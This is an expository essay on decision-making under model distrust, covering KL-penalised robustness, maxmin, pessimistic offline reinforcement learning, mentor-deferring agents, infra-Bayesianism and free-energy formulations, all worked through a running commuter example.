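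For example, a commuter with κ = 0.8 values the bridge at 1.59 and takes the tunnel. Mixing each route half and half with a sure payoff of 0 halves all the payoffs. The bridge is then worth 1.14 and the tunnel 1, so the commuter prefers the bridge. The weaker axiom permits this reversal, which certainty independence rules out. The reversal seems reasonable for someone who worries about errors only when the stakes are high.

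In 2011, Tomasz Strzalecki showed that Savage's sure-thing principle separates the KL penalty from other variational preferences. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some states, changing that common payoff does not change their ranking. People's choices between Ellsberg's bets violate it. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that common payoff to 1 turns them into bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow, and people reverse their preference. An agent with a single reference distribution over the three colours and a KL penalty therefore can't make Ellsberg's choices, no matter how large κ is. It acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with a more cautious utility function, so an observer could mistake its distrust for ordinary risk aversion.

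In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) apply these axioms to statisticians choosing an estimator. They also propose a rule that combines a set of models with a KL penalty, for people who trust some implications of their model but not others. Suppose the commuter has κ = 1 but is certain that the jam chance is no higher than 0.5. The worst case is then 0.5, where the bridge's expected payoff is 2 and the penalty adds 0.14. The bridge is worth 2.14, compared with 1.33 without that limit, so the commuter takes it.

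### Doubting which model, and doubting all of them

A commuter who considers every probability of a jam from 0.1 to 0.4 may worry about not knowing which one is right, which economists call ambiguity. The commuter may also worry that none of them is right, perhaps because jams are not independent draws, which is a fear of misspecification. Esponda and Pouzo's agents have misspecified models but do not worry that they are wrong.

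Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for a rule that handles both worries. The agent has a set Q of structured models, which it takes seriously because it has scientific or practical reasons for them. It also considers unstructured models, which have no such support and serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. The agent penalises an unstructured model according to its distance from the nearest structured one. With the KL divergence as the distance, the rule is

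V = min over q in Q of −(1/κ) ln E_q[exp(−κu)].

In other words, the agent applies Hansen and Sargent's formula to each structured model and takes the lowest result.

The commuter might take the bridge under either worry alone but the tunnel under both. The bridge is worth 2.48 with κ = 0.3 and a single reference model of 0.25, and 2.40 with the full range from 0.1 to 0.4 but no fear of misspecification. With the full range and κ = 0.3, it is worth 1.81, and the commuter takes the tunnel.

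This commuter rejects the bridge even though it is the better option under every model in the set, yielding at least 2.4 in each. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that an agent lacks the second worry, or is misspecification-neutral, if it prefers one option to another whenever that option is better under all its structured models. Within their theory, the only neutral rule is maxmin. They also prove that an agent must be neutral if their independence axiom is strengthened to certainty independence. The choices of an agent that fears misspecification must therefore depend on the size of the stakes, as they did for the commuter with κ = 0.8.

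Overruling unanimous models is sensible if they share a doubtful assumption, because they could all be wrong for the same reason. It is harder to defend if the models come from independent sources with different assumptions. Under the KL version of the rule, the agent does follow unanimous models when comparing two bets with the same prize. It will not prefer a bet on event B to a bet on event A if every model in the set gives A at least as high a probability.

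The minimum over Q comes from an axiom called caution. Suppose an agent is sure that one option is better than another only when it does better under every structured model, after allowing for error in each. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. Under caution, the agent chooses a sure payoff unless the uncertain option is clearly better, so a single model in which the uncertain option does badly can determine the choice. Without caution, the agent can instead take a weighted average over the models.

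An agent can give probabilities to models it believes are all false. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading each weight as the probability that the model is the best approximation to the truth. If there are no ties, exactly one model in the set is the best approximation, even if none of them is true. If the agent measures distance from the truth by KL divergence, a Bayesian agent's beliefs tend to settle on that model, by Berk's theorem.

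### Two penalties or one

An agent that weights its models might distrust the weights as well as the models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues allow a separate penalty parameter for each kind of distrust. Applied economists often use a single penalty on the average forecast instead. Hashidate (2026) proves in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* that this shortcut is valid only if the two parameters are equal.

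Suppose the commuter gives equal weight to two models, which put the chance of a jam at 0.1 and 0.4, an average of 0.25. If κ is 1 for both the models and the weights, the bridge is worth 1.33, the same as with a single model that puts the chance at 0.25. The bridge is worth 1.52 if the commuter distrusts only the models, and 2.83 if the commuter distrusts only the weights. In the last case, the commuter takes the bridge.

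Hashidate shows that, for small amounts of distrust, the agent's overall caution is a weighted average of the two parameters. The weight on the second is the share of the option's variance that comes from disagreement between the models. This share is 12% for the bridge, so most of the commuter's caution comes from distrust of the models. Because the share differs between options, no single κ can describe the agent's choices, and a researcher who sees choices among enough different options could estimate the two parameters separately.

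### Distrust in games

Formenti studies players who distrust their forecasts of one another, and shows that even slight distrust can eliminate a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise. In the earlier example of two commuters, the bridge jams exactly when both take it. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each takes the bridge half the time, so its average payoff is 2, the same as the tunnel's. A commuter who distrusts the half-and-half forecast at all strictly prefers the tunnel, because an error in the forecast could lower only the bridge's payoff. With κ = 0.3, the commuter values the bridge at 1.43.

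The two routes are equally attractive again when the other commuter takes the bridge only 35% of the time. The bridge's average payoff is then 2.58, but the commuters value it at 2 because they don't trust the 35%. Formenti calls a combination of policies like this a robust Nash equilibrium and proves that one exists if the penalty is continuous.

### Choosing the set or κ

None of these axioms specifies how large an agent's set should be or how much the agent should distrust its model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat the set as a given part of the decision problem.

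The obvious source for a set is data. Suppose the commuter has records for 20 days, five of which had jams. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of a jam runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, so the bridge guarantees more than 2. A 99% interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.54, so the bridge guarantees less than 2. The commuter's route therefore depends on the confidence level, which is set by statistical convention rather than by anything about the traffic. Both intervals also assume that jams are independent and that the chance of a jam is constant, so they allow for sampling error but not for a wrong model.

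Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, derive the set from two separate inputs, the agent's beliefs about the models and its attitude to ambiguity. In one version, the agent may raise the weight on any model by up to a fixed factor. If the commuter gives equal weight to 0.1 and 0.4, the range is 0.22 to 0.28 with a factor of 1.2, and 0.1 to 0.4 with a factor of 2. As evidence concentrates the commuter's beliefs on one model, the range shrinks without any change in attitude. But the range can never extend beyond the models the commuter considered, so they handle misspecification in a separate step based on KL divergence.

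When an agent plans against a set of distributions wide enough to include the truth, the set can also include alternatives that are further from the truth than the agent's own model. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with data in which 20% of the observations are outliers. The outliers pulled the Bayesian forecast away from the true distribution, so that the truth was at a KL divergence of 0.38 from the forecast, while a badly wrong alternative was at only 0.18. Any set centred on the forecast and wide enough to include the truth therefore also included the bad alternative, which could make the agent too cautious. A smaller set would have left out the truth and could have made the agent overconfident.

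Dellaporta and colleagues replace both the forecast and the measure of distance with versions that outliers affect less. In the same example, the truth was then closer than the bad alternative, at a distance of 0.55 compared with 0.65. Their method also outperformed other Bayesian and data-based methods at ordering stock and choosing investments when the model was misspecified. The method reduces the problem of choosing a size for the set but does not remove it.

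Economists often choose κ so that a statistical test between the worst-case model and the reference model, using the available data, would still be wrong at least, say, 10% of the time. At κ = 0.55, where the commuter is about to switch routes, the worst-case jam chance is 0.75, compared with 0.25 in the reference model. With five days of records, a test between the two is wrong about 10% of the time, so this much distrust is just acceptable. With 20 days of records, the error rate is about 1%. To bring it back to 10%, κ has to fall to just under 0.3, and the commuter then takes the bridge.

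This method usefully makes κ fall as evidence accumulates, but there are good reasons to dispute it. A model that is hard to rule out may still be implausible. At κ = 0.3 the worst case is a jam chance of 0.53, which the commuter considers because it would be bad for someone on the bridge, not because anything suggests it is true. The calibration also depends on the payoffs. If every payoff doubles, the same κ produces a more extreme worst case, so the commuter has to halve κ to keep the same error rate. The 10% threshold is also a convention, like the 95% interval.

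A deeper disagreement is about whether κ should depend on data at all. Andrews and colleagues treat it as a preference that the decision-maker has to supply, so two commuters with identical records could reasonably choose different values of κ, just as they could differ in how much they dislike risk. This view is consistent, but it gives little help to a commuter who doesn't know how much distrust is appropriate.

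Andrews and colleagues offer statisticians two partial answers. First, in some problems the choice of estimator doesn't depend on κ. With squared error, a large sample and no known restrictions on how the model might be wrong, the ordinary maximum likelihood estimator is optimal for any amount of distrust. Second, when κ does matter, a statistician can look for a rule that performs reasonably well across the whole range of κ. In a case with one parameter and one restriction, two simple types of rule did this almost as well as much more flexible ones.

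Being as cautious as possible doesn't avoid the choice either. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if an agent allows for too many ways of being wrong, the analysis may offer little of value. Suppose the commuter also worries that the tunnel might flood, giving a payoff of 0, and sets no upper limit on the chance of a flood or a jam. The worst case on every route, including the back road, is then 0, so the worst-case rule gives the commuter no reason to prefer any of them.

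## What does pessimism cost an agent that must learn?

The worst-case commuter who put the chance of a jam between 0.1 and 0.6 chose the tunnel. If that commuter never uses the bridge and hears nothing about it, the range never narrows, so they take the tunnel every day, even if the true chance is 0.25 and the bridge would give them 1 more point a day.

Planning further ahead does not help. Suppose the commuter plans for 1,000 days and considers trying the bridge for the first 20. If the true chance is 0.25, the trial could gain nearly 1,000 points, and if it is 0.6, the trial loses 8 points on average. But the tunnel guarantees 2,000 points, and any plan that includes a bridge trip guarantees less, so a worst-case planner rejects the trial.

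An optimistic agent instead values each action at the top of its range. The bridge then looks worth 3.6, so the commuter tries it, and if it is worth less, the commuter will learn this from the jams. Unlike a pessimist's mistakes, an optimist's mistakes produce the evidence that corrects them. But optimism is a bad policy if a single try can do lasting harm or if the agent cannot try anything.

### Learning from fixed data

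*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) studies an agent that must learn from existing data, such as health records or logs of human driving, and cannot collect more. Because the agent cannot explore, pessimism cannot discourage it from exploring.

Suppose a new commuter chooses a route using a neighbour's diary, which records 100 trips over the bridge and one trip on each of 50 side streets. The average payoff is 3 for the bridge and 1 for every side street, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 2. The highest payoff among the 50 single trips will typically be about 5.5. A commuter who picks the route with the highest average in the diary will therefore almost certainly choose a side street and get an average payoff of 1 a day. Jin and colleagues use the term spurious correlation for this problem, in which the agent tends to choose an action because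 its value happens to be overestimated.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty, Γ(a), from each estimate. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. When there are finitely many states and actions, the penalty can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times someone tried the action, as in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021). With a penalty of 6/√n, which is three standard errors, the bridge scores about 2.4 and the best-looking side street about −0.5, so the commuter takes the bridge.

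If the penalties cover the errors, the agent loses at most 2Γ(a\*) compared with choosing the best action, a\*, or 1.2 in this example. The chosen action is worth at least its penalised estimate, which is at least as high as that of a\* because the agent chose the highest. The penalised estimate of a\* is at most 2Γ(a\*) below its true value, because the estimate may be too low by Γ(a\*) and the agent then subtracts Γ(a\*) again. The bound does not depend on how many side streets there are or how badly the diary covers them. In a problem with many steps, the bound is twice the sum of the expected penalties along the best policy's path.

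Pessimism does much worse if the data barely cover the best action. If one side street is really worth 5, the commuter will choose it less than 5% of the time, and the bound on the loss rises to 12, which is too high to be useful. Jin and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. No method can improve on pessimism's worst-case guarantee there by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the problem. This result covers only the worst case, so it does not show that pessimism does best on typical data.

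Optimistic agents add this penalty to their estimates, instead of subtracting it, when they can still explore. A commuter who added 6/√n would drive each poor side street about five more times before giving up on it. That would lose about 500 points over the 50 streets, but the commuter would probably find a street worth 5 if there was one. So uncertainty about an action is a reason to try it if the agent can learn from the result, but to avoid it if the agent has to commit now.

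The penalty covers only sampling error, because Jin and colleagues assume that the records come from the same process the agent will face. If roadworks have started since the neighbour moved away, 100 good trips over the bridge will make the commuter wrongly confident in that route.

### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent that can act but is too pessimistic to explore could let someone else explore for it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent has a prior over models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%. It then finds the policy with the best worst case among those models. Raising the threshold makes the agent more pessimistic.

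The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person or an existing policy known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

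Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any unprecedented event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. This holds even if nobody tells the agent which events are dangerous or describes them to it.

For each event, the proof uses an extra model that is identical to the true world until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. Evidence gathered before the event therefore can't lower this model's probability relative to the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it always considers the extra model, so any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor causes the event and rewards continue, the extra model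 is ruled out and the agent is free to cause the event too.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and the extra model is a thousand times less likely. To guarantee a 99% chance of respecting the precedent, the agent must consider models covering 99.99999% of its belief. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the probability of the true model.

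The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If the mentor always takes the tunnel, "the agent crosses the bridge" is an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cross it. The agent therefore gives up discovering better actions that the mentor never takes, but it can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor does take. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

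Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and their agent needs too much computation to run except with very simple models. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor. They explain that no general bound on regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, can exist in worlds with traps. Suppose one of two roads leads off a cliff and nothing indicates which. An agent that must pick one has an even chance of losing everything, and later learning cannot make up for the loss. A mentor who knows the roads removes this problem, but only for the roads the mentor uses.

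### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Infra-Bayesianism drops the assumption that the true world is among the agent's models. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, first presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest unspecified, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe.

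On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy illustrated this with an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. A hypothesis might specify every second digit and leave the others open. Similarly, a commuter might suspect that the bridge is always clear on even-numbered dates but have no idea about odd ones. The commuter's hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the bridge is always clear on even dates. This set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

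The commuter evaluates a plan by its worst case within the set. The best plan is to take the bridge on even dates and the tunnel on odd ones, which averages 3 a day whatever happens on odd dates. A Bayesian would also need probabilities for the odd dates, when traffic might depend on something too complex for any of its hypotheses, such as the plans of thousands of other drivers. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because they give probability zero to everything they cannot compute.

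An infra-Bayesian agent has many of these hypotheses and a prior over them. If hypothesis i is the set Ψᵢ and has prior weight wᵢ, the value of a plan π is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ min E_μ[u | π],

where the minimum for each hypothesis runs over the distributions μ in Ψᵢ. The agent averages across hypotheses like a Bayesian and takes the worst case within each one. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If there is only one hypothesis, it is the maxmin rule.

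Suppose the commuter gives 90% weight to the hypothesis that the chance of a jam is between 0.1 and 0.4, and 10% to the hypothesis that anything could happen on the bridge. The bridge is worth 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.16, so the commuter takes it. If the weights are 80% and 20%, the bridge is worth only 1.92, so the commuter takes the tunnel. A maxmin agent that put all these possibilities in one set would value the bridge at 0 and take the tunnel no matter how unlikely the second hypothesis was.

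### Updating without abandoning the plan

A worst-case agent can abandon a plan for no good reason if it responds to new evidence in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set.

Suppose it rains on half of all mornings. On dry mornings the tunnel is closed for cleaning, so the commuter has to use the bridge. The commuter has two models and no probabilities for them. Under model A, the bridge is clear when it is dry and jammed when it is wet. The reverse is true under model B. If the commuter plans to take the bridge on wet mornings too, the bridge will be clear half the time under either model, which guarantees an average of 2. If the commuter plans to take the tunnel on wet mornings, the average is 3 under A but only 1 under B. A commuter who follows the worst-case rule therefore plans to take the bridge.

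If it then rains and the commuter simply updates both models, the bridge is worth 0 under A and 4 under B, while the tunnel is worth 2 under both. A commuter using the worst-case rule now chooses the tunnel. But taking the tunnel whenever it rains is the plan that guarantees only 1.

The commuter changes their mind because they have forgotten about the dry mornings, which made B the model to worry about. The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of those mornings by attaching two numbers to each model: a scale, which is the probability under the model of what has happened, and an offset, which is the probability-weighted payoff under the model from what did not happen. The scale is 0.5 under both models. The offset is 0.5 × 4 = 2 under A and 0 under B. Under each model, the agent then scores an action by the offset plus the scale times the action's expected payoff now.

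| On a wet morning | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Tunnel | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |

The commuter takes the bridge, as planned. The full rule also rescales the scores, which does not change their order. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need the offset, because with a single distribution the offset adds the same amount to every action.

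The drawback of consistency is that the commuter's choice in the rain now depends on what would have happened if it had been dry, which may seem irrelevant once it is wet. This dependence makes sense for someone who faces many such mornings and wants a guarantee for all of them together, but it is harder to defend for someone who will make the trip only once.

### What the guarantees promise

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that agents can learn hypotheses of this kind. In its framework, a model assigns each action a convex set of outcome distributions. In every round, nature may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. A model is true if nature always chooses from the model's sets, so several models can be true at once.

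Regret under a true model is the best worst-case reward that model allows, summed over all rounds, minus the agent's expected total reward. An agent with low regret under every true model does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. This standard is weaker than the usual one in adversarial learning, which compares the agent with the best choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy use the weaker standard because, in some robust MDPs, regret by the usual standard must grow exponentially with episode length.

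The guarantee also gives a pessimist a reason to explore. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.25 every day. The model with a range of 0.1 to 0.6 is true and guarantees only 2 a day, so a commuter who always takes the tunnel has no regret under that model. But if the commuter also considers a model with a range of 0.2 to 0.3, which is also true and guarantees 2.8, always taking the tunnel leads to a regret of 0.8 a day. The commuter therefore has to try the bridge to keep regret low.

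A prior can have the same effect. Suppose the commuter gives the narrow model a weight of 10% and the wide one 90%. A 20-day trial of the bridge then adds about 70 points to the value of a 1,000-day plan through the narrow model. It subtracts fewer than about 10 through the wide one, provided the commuter keeps counting jams and returns to the tunnel if they become frequent. A maxmin agent ignores the narrow model, so it would reject the trial.

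For problems with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, Appel and Kosoy give an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the average regret per episode falls to a tenth under the new bound and to about a fifth under the old one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower than the old one only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, which is 300 million episodes for a problem with 100 states, 3 actions and 10 steps. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with √T is an open question.

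### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm more likely to give a point is also a trap that occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The reported figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the trap went off on 1% of pulls.

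The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had none and considered the worse of the two cases. All the agents used ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward. Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows everything about the world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
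|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always take the action that currently looks best. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts on it, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior. That agent still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

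The agent with the wrong prior seems to have found the arm with the higher reward and pulled it until a catastrophe occurred. At a 1% risk per pull, 63% of such runs would include a catastrophe within 100 pulls, close to the 65% observed. The infra-Bayesian agent worked out which arm had the lower reward and stayed with it, because only that arm was safe in both kinds of world. In a safe world, it therefore pulled the worse arm about 99 times out of 100, for a regret of 99 × 0.4 = 39.6. Staying with that arm also gave it almost no evidence about whether there was a trap.

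The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 is misleadingly low because the median doesn't reflect the rare risky world. By a rough calculation, its average regret in the mostly safe setting is about 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian's 39.

The choice of priors accounts for much of the result. Once an agent knows which arm has the higher reward, choosing that arm is better only if the chance of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 50%, or even 10%, would therefore have avoided the trap much as the infra-Bayesian did. The Bayesian that failed gave a 1% probability to a risky world when 99% of worlds were risky. Aryal and colleagues did not report the opposite case, in which a Bayesian has a prior of 99% but most worlds are safe. That agent would presumably have lost about as much reward as the infra-Bayesian. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from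 a prior that understates the risk, but it loses about as much reward as a prior that overstates it.

In another test, one arm paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, whose payoff probability never falls below 0.4, and would have continued even if the first arm had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later. But the agent had only one hypothesis. If it had also considered the hypothesis that the first arm always pays off at least 60% of the time, it could have had a reason to learn from that arm's success.

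These problems are very small, with two arms and no states to plan through. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept and say extending it to large sets of hypotheses remains an open problem.

### Is the worst case a sensible guide?

The worst case can be very different from what usually happens. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but sensible people don't act on that assumption. An agent that cannot list every possibility also may not know what the worst case is.

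Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over hypotheses and assumes the worst only about what those hypotheses leave open. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true and plan accordingly. Kosoy defends taking the minimum within each hypothesis because it guarantees that the agent will eventually earn at least the worst-case value if the hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it. Assuming the best within each hypothesis would give no such guarantee.

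The prior also lets the agent allow for disasters it can do nothing about and still prefer one option to another. The commuter who set no limit on jams or floods had no reason to prefer any route, because each had a worst case of 0. Suppose an infra-Bayesian commuter makes "anything could happen on any route" a separate hypothesis with a weight of 5%, and gives the other 95% to a jam chance between 0.1 and 0.4. The first hypothesis adds 0 to the value of every route, so it has no effect on the choice. The bridge is worth 0.95 × 2.4 = 2.28 and the tunnel 0.95 × 2 = 1.90, so the commuter takes the bridge.

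This answers the objection only if the agent assigns probabilities to the right uncertainties. In the trap bandit, the researchers assigned no probabilities to "safe" and "risky", so the agent behaved as if the trap were there. If they had made the two cases separate hypotheses with weights of 99% and 1%, the same agent would have acted like the Bayesian. We can use the theory to work out the consequences of either choice, but the modeller has to decide which uncertainties should have probabilities.

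The guarantee is also only as strong as the hypotheses that turn out to be true. It requires a true partial description of the world that is useful for choosing actions. This is much easier to satisfy than realizability, because the description need not be complete. If the only true hypothesis is that anything could happen, the guaranteed payoff is 0, and an agent can meet that guarantee by taking the back road every day.

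## When are noise, information cost and robustness the same mathematics?

The free-energy model of a limited chooser and Hansen and Sargent's model of a distrustful one use the same formula with opposite signs. If a distribution q gives the probabilities of outcomes with utilities u, the formula values them together at

F = (1/β) ln E_q[exp(βu)].

When β is positive, q is the agent's default policy and F is the certainty equivalent of a choice among its options. When β is negative, q is the agent's model of the world and F is the value of a gamble under a KL-penalised worst case, with distrust parameter κ = −β.

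### From the maximum to the minimum

As β grows, exp(βu) becomes so much larger for the best outcome that the others hardly matter. If the best outcome has utility u₁ and probability q₁, F is close to u₁ + (1/β) ln q₁, which approaches u₁. When β is large and negative, the worst outcome dominates in the same way. Near zero, the formula is approximately

F ≈ E[u] + (β/2) Var[u],

so it approaches the mean. A positive β adds a bonus for variability and a negative β subtracts a charge for it. (Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, print a minus sign before the variance, but their description of the result requires a plus.)

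The table applies the formula to the bridge alone, where q is the chance of a jam, and to the choice among all three routes, where q is the habit (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

| β | Bridge: 4 if clear, 0 if jammed | Three routes, worth 3, 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 0.20 |
| Near 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 1.27 |
| Plus infinity | 4 | 3 |

The sign of β depends on whether the selection is made for or against the commuter's interests. The commuter picks the route, so a positive β makes sense in the last column. The 0.20 there would apply if an adversary with limited powers picked the route instead. Traffic determines whether the bridge jams, so a positive β in the middle column assumes that traffic conditions are selected in the commuter's favour. This assumption caused the excessive optimism in KL control.

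### Decisions that mix both signs

The commuter chooses a route and then traffic determines the payoff, so a full model can use a separate parameter for each step. Ortega and Braun first value each action with the environment's parameter and then apply the agent's own:

V(a) = −(1/κ) ln Σ p(s|a) exp(−κu(a,s)), and p(a) ∝ q(a) exp(βV(a)).

When β is very large and κ is near zero, this is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. When both are very large, it is the minimax rule, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

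Ortega and colleagues extend the idea to decision trees of any length, giving each branching point its own parameter. As with the soft Bellman equation, the planner works backwards from the end and applies the formula for F at each point. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2016) develops a planner of this kind for MDPs, with one parameter for the limit on planning and another for distrust of the model.

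The next table shows how the two parameters interact for the commuter with the back-road habit.

| Limit on planning | Distrust of the model | Bridge | Tunnel | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | κ near 0 | 56.6% | 20.8% | 22.6% |
| β = 1 | κ = 1 | 19.8% | 38.5% | 41.7% |
| β = 3 | κ near 0 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| β = 3 | κ = 1 | 11.7% | 86.6% | 1.7% |

Distrust lowers the value the commuter gives the bridge, and the planning limit keeps the commuter's choices closer to habit. With β = 1 and κ = 1, the back road becomes the most common choice, although a distrustful commuter with no planning limit would always take the tunnel.

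Separate parameters also let an agent trust some of its probabilities and distrust others. Ortega and colleagues use this to explain a version of Ellsberg's experiment with two boxes of 100 black and white balls. People know the proportions in only one box, and most prefer to bet on that box whichever colour wins. Suppose the known box is half black, a winning ball pays 10, and the agent gives equal probability to all 101 possible mixtures in the other box. If the agent applies κ = 1 to the mixture but takes the ordinary expected value over the draw of a ball, a bet on either colour is worth 2.26 with the unknown box and 5 with the known box. If it applied κ = 1 to the draw as well, both boxes would be worth 0.69 and the preference would disappear.

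### The imagined opponent

In the examples so far, the agent distrusts its model of the environment's step. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that the KL penalty on the agent's own choice also has an adversarial interpretation. An agent that maximises free energy behaves as if an imaginary opponent will see its policy and then lower the payoff of each action a by C(a), or raise it if C(a) is negative.

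The opponent can't choose any reductions it likes. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, express the limit as a budget:

Σ q(a) exp(βC(a)) ≤ 1.

Large payoff reductions use up the budget quickly, especially on actions that are common under the default policy. The opponent has to raise one payoff to lower another.

The link to free energy takes two steps. First, the formula for the certainty equivalent holds for any set of numbers, including the reductions. So for every policy p,

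Σ p(a)C(a) − (1/β) KL(p‖q) ≤ (1/β) ln Σ q(a) exp(βC(a)).

The budget makes the right-hand side zero or less, which means that the opponent's average reduction can't exceed the KL charge. Second, the opponent can reach that limit by choosing C(a) = (1/β) ln(p(a)/q(a)). The average of these reductions is exactly the KL charge, and they use the whole budget because the sum becomes Σ p(a) = 1. The agent's worst-case payoff is therefore its expected utility minus the KL charge, which is its free energy. (Ortega and Lee scale the opponent's penalty differently, which shifts every reduction by the same constant unless β = 1.)

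For the commuter with the back-road habit and β = 1, the figures are as follows.

| | Bridge | Tunnel | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Habit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Best policy | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.226 |
| Opponent's reduction | 1.734 | 0.734 | −1.266 |
| Value after the reduction | 1.266 | 1.266 | 1.266 |

The opponent leaves every route worth the same, so the commuter is indifferent between them. Ortega and Lee point out that this indifference is typical of a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise. The commuter still has a reason to keep the policy, because the opponent would respond to a different one. Against this opponent, randomising in the right proportions secures 1.266, compared with 0.697 for always taking the bridge and 0.5 for following the habit.

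Brekelmans and colleagues show that this indifference holds only for the best policy. With some divergences other than KL, the best policy never uses the worst actions. The agent then isn't indifferent, because the opponent leaves those actions worth less than the others.

### What the hedge protects against

Ortega and Lee conclude that agents who randomise are protecting themselves from undesired outcomes. This holds for payoff changes within the opponent's budget. For example, if the bridge becomes worth 1 less and the back road 0.25 more, the sum in the budget is 0.995. The commuter's average payoff is then 1.61, which is above 1.266.

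But the budget never allows a loss on one route without a gain on another. Lowering the value of the bridge by just 0.1 brings the sum to 1.01, above the limit of 1. This is a serious gap, because a higher chance of a jam lowers the value of the bridge and does nothing for the other routes. If the true chance is 0.7, the randomising commuter averages 1.10, less than the supposedly secure 1.266. Always taking the bridge would earn 1.2, and always taking the tunnel would earn 2. Randomising beats always taking the bridge only if the chance of a jam is above 0.76, and the tunnel is already the best route once that chance exceeds 0.5.

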